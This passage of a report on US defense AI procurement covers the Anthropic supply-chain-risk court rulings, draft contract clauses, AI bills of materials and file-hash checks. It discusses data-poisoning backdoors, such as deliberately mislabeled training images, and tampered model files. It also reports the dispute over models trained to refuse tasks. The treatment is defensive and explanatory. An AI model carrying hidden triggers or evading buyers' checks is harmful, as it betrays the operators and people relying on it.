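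Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and had violated the company's right to due process. On due process, she relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. In that case, the court held that being put on the list affects a legal interest that due process protects. Under Lin's ruling, the department can still choose another AI vendor.

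The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

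On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, reasoned that Anthropic was "manipulating" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks. He read manipulation, unlike sabotage, as not implying bad intent, so Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage".

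This partly conflicts with Lin's finding that the limits in the Pentagon's usage policy were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic cannot add a limit to a model that the department already runs, but it can train the next model to refuse. The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the majority also counted past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

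The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for the company's opinions on AI policy, and that prompt notice after the exclusion, with an opportunity to contest it, satisfied due process. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the act to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that under the majority's reading a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

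Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by then.

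### Usage restrictions as a supply-chain risk

Unless the D.C. Circuit reverses itself, a supplier's own usage restrictions can count as a supply-chain risk under section 4713, at least if the supplier trains them into the model. This holds even if the supplier is American, discloses the restrictions and means no harm. The only final ruling under section 3252 went the other way, but it came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other courts. The government needs only one valid designation to exclude Anthropic, so its loss in California makes little difference to a defense contractor. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a National Law Review article by outside lawyers, advises contractors to treat the exclusion as an active requirement and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Claude. If the staff assistant ran on Claude, its contractor would have to replace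 the model.

It is still unclear whether a written restriction would count if it is not trained into the model. Suppose an open-weight model's license forbids its use in weapons, but the model performs any task a user gives it. Katsas's reasoning about training would not apply directly. The department might reply that the maker could train the restriction into a later version, but a contractor with its own copy of the weights could decline the update.

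The scope of "manipulate" is also uncertain. Most commercial AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so on a literal reading nearly all of them create a supply-chain risk. Their main remaining protection is the requirement that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available. The Anthropic case suggests that this protection is weak. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment points out that the department invoked a rarely used statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Ending its own agreement with Anthropic would not have stopped contractors from building Claude into their products, but a term in the contractors' contracts might have.

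Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority also disagree about whether the government was retaliating, although they looked at largely the same events. The government has appealed Lin's March order to the federal appeals court for the western states, which put the case on hold to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

An openly stated restriction is much easier for a buyer to deal with than a backdoor, although section 4713 can cover both. The restriction concerns the model's behavior, not its integrity. Before signing a contract, the army could give the staff assistant a few hundred lawful tasks like those its officers expect to need and count how many it refuses.

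## Security and disclosure requirements in defense AI contracts

Once the army has a supplier it may lawfully use, the contract is its main way to make that supplier protect a model and disclose what went into it. The United States has few standard terms for this. Congress ordered some in December 2025, but the Department of Defense does not appear to have published any by November 2026. In July 2026, the department also suspended part of the certification program that Congress wanted to build on. For now, a program office that wants to know which models and datasets went into its vehicle detector has to write its own disclosure requirement.

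### The framework in section 1513

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow it. The framework covers an AI system and all the components involved in developing and deploying it:

- source code;
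- trained weights;
- details of the methods and algorithms;
- data used in development;
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy.

The last item is easy to overlook, but someone who alters the test software can make a bad detector pass.

The framework must address supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks". The section has nothing more specific on poisoning, so the department will have to decide what to require of contractors. The department could require a record of where every training image came from, or only a statement that the contractor considered the risk. The framework must also cover insider threats, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

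The act requires security to be proportional to the harm that would result if someone stole or tampered with the system. For the "most highly capable" systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The act does not define that term or set the number of security levels. It requires the department to fit the requirements to each contractor's task, so a company that only stores model weights should have different duties from one that trains a model.

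The strictest level makes most sense for a company with secret weights that a foreign intelligence service would like to steal. It would do less for the staff assistant's open-weight base model, which the same service can download for free. The danger to that model is tampering, and much of that danger arises before the contractor has the files. The section applies only to companies that have an agreement with the department, so the prime contractor would have to pass the duties on to the detector's labeling firm, as with the ban in section 1532.

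Congress told the Secretary of Defense to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this instruction with a January 2026 memo in which Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They expect the department to favor speed, and suggest that Congress will have to press it to take tampering and similar risks seriously.

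Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that the act sets no deadline for the framework itself. The act required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026. That date passed, according to the Washington Examiner's July opinion article *Binders won’t stop bullets* (2026). The department may have sent the update to the committees privately, since the act does not require publication.

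### The suspended certification program

Congress wanted the department to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC verifies that contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their own systems. It has three levels, and the department planned to introduce it in four phases. Under Phase 1, which began in November 2025, contractors assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have required many of them to pass an assessment by an outside firm.

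On 13 July 2026, the Department of Defense suspended CMMC Phase 2 and all later milestones and began a 60-day review, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). The department told contracting officers to remove the suspended requirements from open solicitations, and from existing contracts by the next option period or scheduled modification. A further memo on 3 September confirmed the suspension, which was still in force at the time of a congressional hearing on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

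The suspension of CMMC deadlines does not repeal section 1513 or prevent the department from amending the DFARS directly. But if the department attached its AI framework to CMMC today, most contractors would assess their own protection of weights and training data. The department has kept only "select government-led assessments" as an independent check, according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Program managers may still require additional protections where law and regulation allow, according to the same article, so an army office does not have to wait for the framework to ask for them.

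The False Claims Act gives contractors a legal reason to assess their own security honestly, because it lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the department alleged missing security plans, incomplete controls and inaccurate assessments, but identified no cyberattack or data breach.

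Prime contractors can also demand more than the department does. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and another 39.5% had not decided, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin assesses contractors for CMMC, so it has an interest in the result.

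Even a fully restored CMMC would leave much of the problem unsolved, because it is meant to keep information confidential. It would probably apply to the army documents used to fine-tune the staff assistant, and the contractor might have to include its cloud training environment in the assessment. It would not apply to the public photographs used to train the detector's vision model. A contractor could pass every CMMC check and still unknowingly deliver a backdoored model it had downloaded.

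### Duties that fall on the department

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt its own policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in saved model files. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. A report due on 31 August 2026 was to identify gaps in current practice and assess the risks of unauthorized AI software and of models from countries of concern. Neither document appears to be public. Both matter to suppliers, since program offices would probably copy the policy's standards into contracts.

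Another provision, section 1533, requires the department to create a standard framework for assessing AI models, including their development documentation and test procedures. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The staff assistant would easily qualify, but a vehicle detector used by a few drone crews might not, even though its errors could get people killed within minutes.

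### What the October 2026 templates require

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, sent to acquisition leaders on 20 October. The templates implement M-26-04, a White House Office of Management and Budget memo that supports President Trump's order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

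The office that needs the model uses the first template to select the transparency requirements for the purchase. The second template is solicitation language listing the documents vendors must submit to show compliance. The third is contract language for the description of the work. Compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but offices may adapt the templates to the purchase and its risk. According to an attachment, a contractor close to the model's developer can usually supply more information than one further down the supply chain.

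These documents do not replace provenance checks, because a vendor could show that a model gives neutral answers without revealing who labeled its data or which model it was derived from. The order covers only language models, so it applies to the staff assistant but not to the vehicle detector. The templates are still useful to a program office because they make documentation a formal part of the proposal, and the office could add questions about lineage to the same submission.

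### GSA's draft "American AI" clause

The most detailed draft terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. In March 2026 it proposed a clause for its Schedules, the standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the clause the most comprehensive attempt so far to define contractors' duties when they use AI on federal work.

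Under the draft, contractors would have to disclose every AI system used on the contract within 30 days of award, report security incidents within 72 hours and notify the government of certain changes to the AI or its suppliers. They could use only "American AI Systems", which the draft defines as systems "developed and produced" in the United States. It does not explain how to apply that test to a model with contributors in several countries. The draft also excludes AI components developed or controlled by non-U.S. entities, so it would bar British and French models as well as Chinese ones.

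The draft would make the contractor responsible for compliance by "Service Providers", companies that supply or license the AI but are not party to the contract. The draft's terms would override these companies' standard licenses. The government would own any fine-tuned model made for it. It could also use the AI for any lawful purpose, and the AI could not refuse a task on the basis of the supplier's policies. These last two terms reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to Mondaq (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, takes the same position and orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use.

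GSA took comments on the proposed clause for only two weeks and planned to add it to Schedule contracts in March or April, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). It is unclear whether GSA did so. A military buyer should treat the proposed text as a source of ideas and check the current Schedule contract before relying on the clause.

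### Proposals for incident reports and oversight

In May 2026 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed an AI incident program for the fiscal 2027 defense bill. Under the draft, the Defense Department would track incidents, such as an AI system operating outside its approved limits, and vulnerabilities, such as a weakness that could compromise the system's integrity. A backdoor would count as a vulnerability even if nobody had used it.

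Subcontractors at any tier could make protected disclosures, so an employee of the detector's labeling firm could report suspicious edits directly to the department. But the protection is narrow, since a person who reports in good faith would be protected only from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", according to Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The law firm also notes that the draft doesn't make clear who would have to report. A subcommittee draft can change or be dropped before a defense bill becomes law.

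*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would require companies with AI agreements worth at least $100 million with the Department of Defense to disclose who has access to their weights and training, along with any sabotage of their models or data. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of finding them to be material.

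The bill suits the largest AI laboratories, whose Pentagon agreements can exceed that threshold. It would probably not cover the contractor for the vehicle detector, and it would not cover a publisher of free weights that has no agreement with the department, however many military systems contain its model.

### Clauses for the two invented systems

Until standard terms exist, the army could put five duties into its own contracts. The table outlines them for the vehicle detector and the staff assistant.

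| Clause | Vehicle detector | Staff assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of lineage | Base vision model and its ancestors, imagery seller, labeling firm, source of each batch of footage | Base language model and its ancestors, adapters, quantized builds, fine-tuning data |
| Flow-down to subcontractors | Labeling firm and imagery seller accept the same duties in writing | Every firm that fine-tunes, converts or hosts the model accepts them |
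| Audit access | Labels, with who made and changed each one; training logs | Weights, fine-tuning data and training logs |
| Notice of changes | Before retraining, a new source of footage or a new labeling firm | Before new weights, a new adapter or a new supplier |
| Incident reports | Suspected tampering with images, labels or weights | Suspected tampering with weights, or theft of the army's documents |

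The contractor should disclose the lineage of its models and datasets in its proposal, because a list that arrives 30 days after award, as under GSA's draft, cannot help the army choose between bidders. For each model and dataset, it should give the version, supplier and file hashes, ideally in a machine-readable AI bill of materials. It should be allowed to answer "unknown" if it explains whom it asked, because punishing every gap would give contractors a reason to guess.

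Flow-down clauses bind only the companies that sign them. Nobody signs for a model downloaded from a public website, so the contractor should instead agree to keep an unchanged copy of the files it downloaded, inspect them, and tell the army if the maker later withdraws them or announces a problem.

To audit a model, the army needs the legal right to hold and examine its weights. The DFARS rules on data rights predate modern AI and fit model weights badly, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026). If the army pays to fine-tune a commercial model, it is unclear who owns the result. The contract should settle ownership in advance and allow the army to give the weights to an independent tester.

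The same article discusses whether retraining after award counts as ordinary maintenance or as a change to the contract. For the staff assistant, the army could treat any new set of weights as a new delivery and keep the old version running until it approves the replacement. The detector may need retraining every few weeks as vehicles and camouflage change. Its contract could allow a shorter notice period for new footage from sources the army has already approved and require full notice for footage from new sources.

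The 72-hour limit in the GSA draft and the Senate bill is a reasonable model for incident reports. The 72 hours should start when the contractor first suspects tampering, because proof may take months. The contractor should also preserve the affected files and report any errors it finds in its lineage disclosure.

### Objections about secrecy and cost

AI developers treat their choice of training data as a trade secret, and a full account of it would help competitors. Wiley Rein adds that broad reporting rules might make contractors hesitate to show the government unfinished models. The army can largely address these concerns by inspecting sensitive records on the supplier's premises, without taking copies, and by limiting reporting duties to versions the supplier offers for delivery. Secrecy is a much weaker reason for a contractor to hide the name of its base model, and the real motive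 may sometimes be price. The National Law Review article warns that a contractor risks liability under the False Claims Act if it licenses a commercial model, calls it "purpose-built" and bills for development work it never did.

A more difficult objection is that contractors cannot control their suppliers. Burr & Forman note that most AI vendors' standard terms are not negotiable. The usual reply, that the contractor chose the vendor and can choose another, is fair when a better-documented model exists. But a small firm that guarantees the conduct of a giant AI laboratory cannot keep that promise. Requiring contractors to question their vendors, record the answers and pass them on would give the army more reliable information than such a guarantee.

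The department's experience with CMMC supports the suppliers on cost. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, the department cited official estimates of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessment and about $388,600 for those that may assess themselves. If the two groups of firms are comparable, the outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the total, so most of the expense would remain if the department gave up the independent check.

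Lyndon Lattie's five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for and pass an assessment. He told Congress that the answer was "to aim the bar at the information that matters", and the same approach would suit AI contracts. A lineage list should be cheap to produce, because competent engineers need most of that information anyway to rebuild their own model. Audits cost far more, so the army could reserve them for systems that can do serious harm and pay for them when the supplier is small.

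## Bills of materials for models and datasets

An army that asks all its contractors for the lineage of their models needs the answers in one format so that it can search them. The usual format is an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM), a machine-readable list of an AI system's models, datasets, software and suppliers. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which many software buyers already request.

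### What a software list leaves out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, the components inside those components, and so on. It is most useful when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, because an organization can then search its SBOMs to find which of its systems contain that component.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners including the National Security Agency, sets out 17 fields. Nine, such as author and date, describe the SBOM itself. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, license, hash, hashing method and relationship to other components.

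For the vehicle detector, these fields work well for the libraries that read the video and the program that draws the boxes, but badly for the model. CISA allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code, so the contractor can leave out the weights, which are numbers. Even if the contractor lists the weights, there is no field for how it trained them. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The training images shaped what the detector does, but it runs without them, so they are not dependencies.

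CISA accepts that AI systems may need more fields, but it adds none and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7 countries.

### The G7 minimum elements

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA, published that guidance with the European Commission in May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, that supplement the ordinary SBOM fields. The elements are voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that using them could help companies comply with parts of the EU's AI Act.

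The ten elements in the metadata cluster describe the bill of materials itself, including who wrote it, when, with which tool, and at what point in development. The author may not be the company that made the component. If the detector's contractor writes an entry for a model it downloaded, everything in that entry about training is second-hand. The cluster also defines dependency more broadly than CISA does. It includes a component "largely derived from" another, so the entry for a fine-tuned model can identify its base model.

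Nine elements cover the whole system, including its components, intended use and the flow of data between its parts. For the staff assistant, the data-flow entry should show whether any part tries to call an outside service, which no part should do on a closed network.

The models cluster is the largest, with 13 elements, including the model's name, version, producer, license, hash, architecture and training methods. CISA's SBOM rules allow one producer for each component, but the G7 version allows several, so a list can name both the company that pretrained a model and any that later fine-tuned it. This matters for the American bans because, with a single field, a contractor could enter "Meta" for a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. Lineage has no element of its own and belongs in the model's description, where software may have trouble finding it. The army should ask for it in the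 dependency field as well.

The guidance lists ten elements for describing each dataset. The provenance element covers the organizations that contributed data, how they collected it, how it was cleaned and labeled, and how any synthetic data was made. The guidance includes labeling steps but does not specifically cover who did the labeling, so a contract should require the labeling firm's name.

The guidance describes the dataset hash as a hash "over the dataset file". If that file contains only the web addresses of images, an attacker who takes over an expired address can replace the images without changing the hash. The contractor should hash the images it downloaded.

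The last three clusters are short:

- Infrastructure (two elements) covers the software needed to run the system and a link to a hardware list.
- Security (four elements) covers protective measures, certifications, the producer's security contact file and known vulnerabilities.
- Performance (two elements) covers security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation, and operating figures, such as uptime and delay.

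The examples in the performance cluster do not include task accuracy, so a contractor could follow them all without stating how often the detector mistakes a truck for a tank.

The working group also considered an element for how much a system decides by itself, but left it out because countries may regulate autonomy in other ways. An army should add it, since an error matters far more if the detector passes its results directly to a weapon than if an analyst checks each one.

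### Two file formats

According to CISA, SPDX and CycloneDX are the two widely used formats for bills of materials, and buyers should accept either. SPDX 3.0.1 (2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as software. It has nine profiles, which are sets of fields for different purposes, and only the core profile is mandatory. A contractor can therefore deliver a valid SPDX file with no AI information unless the contract requires the AI and dataset profiles.

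CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and attaches a model card, a structured description of the model and its limits. The table shows where the formats differ. Its SPDX entries come from the project's own pages and nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which describes the AI fields. Its CycloneDX entries on training and datasets come from *Minimum Elements*, a post on a software tool's issue page whose writer calls the mapping a first take.

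| | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An "AIPackage" | A component of type "machine-learning-model" |
| Training details | Fields in the AI profile | Model parameters inside the model card |
| Datasets | A separate profile for sources, collection, processing and quality | A component of type "data", with a link to any datasheet |
| License | Exactly one concluded-license entry per model | A license field that may be missing |

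SPDX is stricter about a model's origin. An AI package must have a supplier, a download location, a version, a purpose and a release date. SPDX's *AI* profile page also requires a license entry for every model, although the author may enter that they make no assertion about which license applies. The fields that reveal most about a model's behavior, such as measured performance and safety risk, are optional in SPDX too. SPDX also has an optional field for autonomy, which would suit the army's extra element.

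The rules for filling in a bill of materials matter more than its format. The army could accept both formats and publish one list of fields that must always be filled in.

### An AI-BOM for the vehicle detector

CISA's SBOM rules require authors to distinguish information they do not know from information they are withholding. A military buyer also needs to know which entries the contractor can prove and which it only asserts. In this invented AI-BOM, an entry is provable if the army can check it using files or records, and asserted if the army has to take the word of the contractor or its supplier.

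| Component | Can prove | Only asserts | Unknown or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector weights, version 1.4 | Delivered file matches the listed hash | Contractor trained them from the base model and data below, and nothing else | Unknown: whether they contain a backdoor |
| Base vision model, version 2 | Contractor's stored copy matches the file on the maker's page | Maker's account of its training and lineage | Unknown: whether anyone altered it before release |
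| Base model's photographs | Nothing | Maker's statement that they came from public websites | Withheld by maker: the list of images. Unknown: who edited them before collection |
| Aerial imagery, 60,000 frames | Invoice, and hash of the files received | Seller's dates, places and camera types | Unknown: whether anyone edited frames before the seller got them |
| Vehicle labels | Log showing which account made each change | Labeling firm's statement that each account had one user | Unknown: which wrong labels were deliberate |
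| Battlefield footage, 8,000 clips | Hash of the files received | Ally's account of when it filmed them | Withheld by ally: the unit and exact location |
| Software libraries | Scan of the delivered program | Contractor used the same versions for training | Unknown: undiscovered flaws |
| Accuracy of 95% | Army can repeat the test on its own frames | Contractor's results in fog and snow | Unknown: behavior on untested triggers |

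The contractor can prove much about what happened to the files after it received them, but very little about their earlier history. Some of that proof is conditional; the labeling log, for example, is good evidence only if the firm's administrators could not edit it.

The army would first check the producers' names against the legal bans, then work through the unknowns in the right-hand column. Some of these can never be resolved, but the maker of the base model has the list of photographs and might show it to an inspector. If the maker refuses, the army can look for a better-documented model before paying for any fine-tuning.

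When version 1.5 arrives, a program can compare the two lists and report every difference. If the contractor announced only new footage but the comparison also shows a new labeling firm, the army would learn of that change before installing the update.

The list is also useful after an incident. If the base model's maker announces that someone put a backdoor in version 2, the army can search every AI-BOM it holds for that file's hash. It must also search the lineage entries, because a fine-tuned or quantized copy has a different hash but can contain the same backdoor.

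### American defense practice

The US defense department has been slower to set rules for AI-BOMs than for software bills of materials (SBOMs). According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), the joint explanatory statement to the defense act for fiscal year 2026 indicates that SBOM policies "should also apply, where feasible," to the department's AI systems. The statement is guidance on what Congress expects, and "where feasible" gives the department wide discretion.

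Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, published his paper in April 2026 in the proceedings of a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. He lists the lack of a standard AI-BOM among the gaps that neither the act nor Hegseth's January memo fills. His survey of how the Army buys AI describes Project Linchpin, its effort to standardize AI development tools, but no AI-BOM requirement. He proposes a standard with seven parts:

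1. a model card, covering the model's design, origin, performance and known biases;
2. a data card, covering the sources, labeling and gaps of the training and test data;
3. the full history of the training, including settings, computers and intermediate versions;
4. a list of every pretrained model inside the system, with its origin and license;
5. a list of software libraries;
6. the results of adversarial security tests;
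7. the government's rights in each component.

The last two parts would help a military buyer in ways the G7 elements may not. Security test results connect the list of components to the model's behavior. If the AI-BOM also lists the rights for each component, the Navy can check whether it may use a model that the Army bought. Courtney notes that some popular pretrained models have licenses that forbid commercial use, which he considers incompatible with government deployment. But his seven parts do not include hashes or a signature. Without a hash, the Army could have an excellent description of a model but no way to tell whether it describes the file on its disk.

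Courtney wants the AI-BOM to accompany a model between services, so that the receiving service need not start its review from scratch. Hegseth's memo calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of release, but approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months. Courtney therefore proposes three levels of review. Low-risk office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, support systems such as intelligence aids would get a 15-day review, and weapons and targeting systems would need a full safety case.

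The plan's weakness is its lowest level. Courtney's examples of low-risk tools include chatbots and document summarization, so the staff assistant might qualify for the 72-hour check even though it also drafts orders. The department should assign levels by the damage a corrupted model could do, regardless of what office software it resembles.

A recent executive order on defense supply chains comes closer to a mandate. It requires contractors to submit a complete bill of materials that traces parts, equipment and software back to their raw materials, according to Supply Chain Connect's *Setting the Stage for AI Usage for Defense Supply Chains*. Contractors must also vet their suppliers for foreign ownership and report significant risks within 15 days of completing the review. The order mainly concerns physical goods, and it is unclear whether a model counts as software under it. Even if it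 does, the requirement to trace raw materials gives contractors little guidance on how to document training images.

### How much documentation exists

A contractor can document its own fine-tuning, but for the base model it depends on what the maker has published, which is often very little. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. The study used a free tool from OWASP, a software security organization, to generate an AI-BOM in CycloneDX format from each model's public page and files.

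The tool also scores each AI-BOM out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories and computes

$$\text{score} = P \times \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\text{fields present}_i}{\text{fields in category}_i} \times W_i$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of points available in a category, and $P$ is a penalty factor that lowers the score when important fields are missing. Model documentation is worth 30 points, external links 10, and each of the other three categories 20.

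The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. These scores make the publishers' documentation look better than it is, because every file got the full 20 points for required structure, such as a serial number and the name of the format. On the study's category averages, a typical file earned 57 points before penalties, about 44 of them for structure, metadata and basic identity. It earned fewer than 6 of the 30 points available for model documentation.

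About 73% of the files had a license, 39% named a dataset, 17% described technical limitations and 10% had a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 files (0.22%) had a meaningful one. The other descriptions were placeholder text.

The tool probably caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, and it is hard to believe that no publisher wrote one. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Some of the fields that were almost never filled, such as "autonomyType", have SPDX names, although the tool writes CycloneDX. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a buyer gets from an automatic generator than of what publishers have written. A contractor who reads the model's page and research paper should be able to fill in more.

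The gaps also vary by type of model. In the study, about 84% of image-classification models named a dataset, compared with 38% of text-generation models. A buyer is therefore more likely to find a named dataset for the vehicle detector than for the staff assistant, but cannot tell from the name whether anyone tampered with the data.

A link to a research paper is a useful sign when choosing a base model. Of the models with both a paper and a named dataset, 49% described their technical limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. The total score is a poor guide because it is based on how many fields are filled in, not whether the entries are true. A copy from an unknown publisher can therefore score as well as the original. Many of the 269 models that tied for the highest score were republished or quantized copies of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen.

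### False comfort and exposed secrets

An accurate AI-BOM does not prove that a model behaves as intended. Every entry for the vehicle detector could be true, and the model could still have a backdoor because one labeler at the correctly named firm mislabeled a few hundred red cars. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that a list "by itself is not sufficient" for securing the supply chain and must be connected to other security tools. According to CISA, a signature assures the buyer that nobody has changed the list since its author signed it, but the list's accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

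This objection is correct, and it would be decisive if the army used the list instead of testing, as a program office with a 30-day deadline might be tempted to do. When used alongside testing, the list reduces the work by showing testers where to look. If they know which firm labeled which images, they can recheck a sample from each firm. If they know the base model, they can get a copy from its maker for comparison. The list can also help an army identify which of its other systems share a bad component, which behavioral tests cannot do.

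The list's accuracy also depends on its author's honesty. Researchers are trying to reduce this problem by having computers write part of the record during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a system that produces signed AI-BOMs as a model trains. These include hashes of the data and attestations, which are signed statements about how an item was made. Other systems use protected hardware to tie a finished model to its training settings and data. If the detector's contractor used such a system, it could come closer to proving which data it trained on, instead of only asserting it. These systems can't help with a base model whose maker never used one, and they would record a poisoned image like any other training data.

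Secrecy is a more serious objection for an army than for a commercial buyer. The G7 elements include a model's known weaknesses, its security measures and the origin of its data. An enemy with the detector's complete AI-BOM could learn that all the snow footage came from one ally, or that the training data contained few examples of a certain vehicle. It could then move that vehicle with less fear of detection, or concentrate on corrupting the ally's footage. Removing the names but leaving the hashes offers only partial protection, since anyone can hash a public dataset and look for a match.

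The army can keep most of the benefit by dividing the list. CISA's rules allow an SBOM to link to separate lists for individual components if the recipient can access all of them. The rules also allow access controls to keep out unauthorized readers. The detector's main list could identify its software and base model, while a classified annex held the sources of the footage and the known weaknesses. A database of such annexes for every military system would be an obvious target for spies, so the army should keep it on a classified network and limit who can search across programs.

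Contractors may also use secrecy as an excuse. CISA allows a buyer to treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data, and an army could apply the same rule to AI-BOMs. If a detector was trained on an ally's footage of a convoy and the ally will not reveal where it was filmed, the army could reasonably accept the detector after testing it and checking the footage in other ways. But it should not accept a detector if the contractor refuses to name the base model, because the army needs that name to establish whether the detector is legal to use.

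## Checking that the delivered files are the approved ones

An AI-BOM lists a hash for each file, but someone still has to check that the delivered files match those hashes. The checks take little effort, but their order matters because some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them.

### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 256-bit hash, written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. If a delivered file has the same hash as the approved file, the two are for all practical purposes identical.

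This only works if nobody can make two different files with the same hash. To match the SHA-256 hash of an existing file, an attacker would need about $2^{256}$ attempts, far more than any computer could make. A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because it can design both files itself, submit the harmless one for approval and deliver the other. With SHA-256, even that takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. Researchers have made such pairs of files for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so the army should not accept hashes made with either.

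The army should also receive the approved hash by a different route from the file, since an attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the hash posted there.

### Signatures

Digital signatures use a pair of keys generated by the signer's software. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The software uses the data and the private key to produce a short signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data.

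A language model is a folder of files, including several pieces of weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format, OMS, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how the signer's software hashes every file, puts the hashes in a list called a manifest, and signs the list:

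$$m = \{(p_1, H(f_1)), \ldots, (p_n, H(f_n))\}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m)$$

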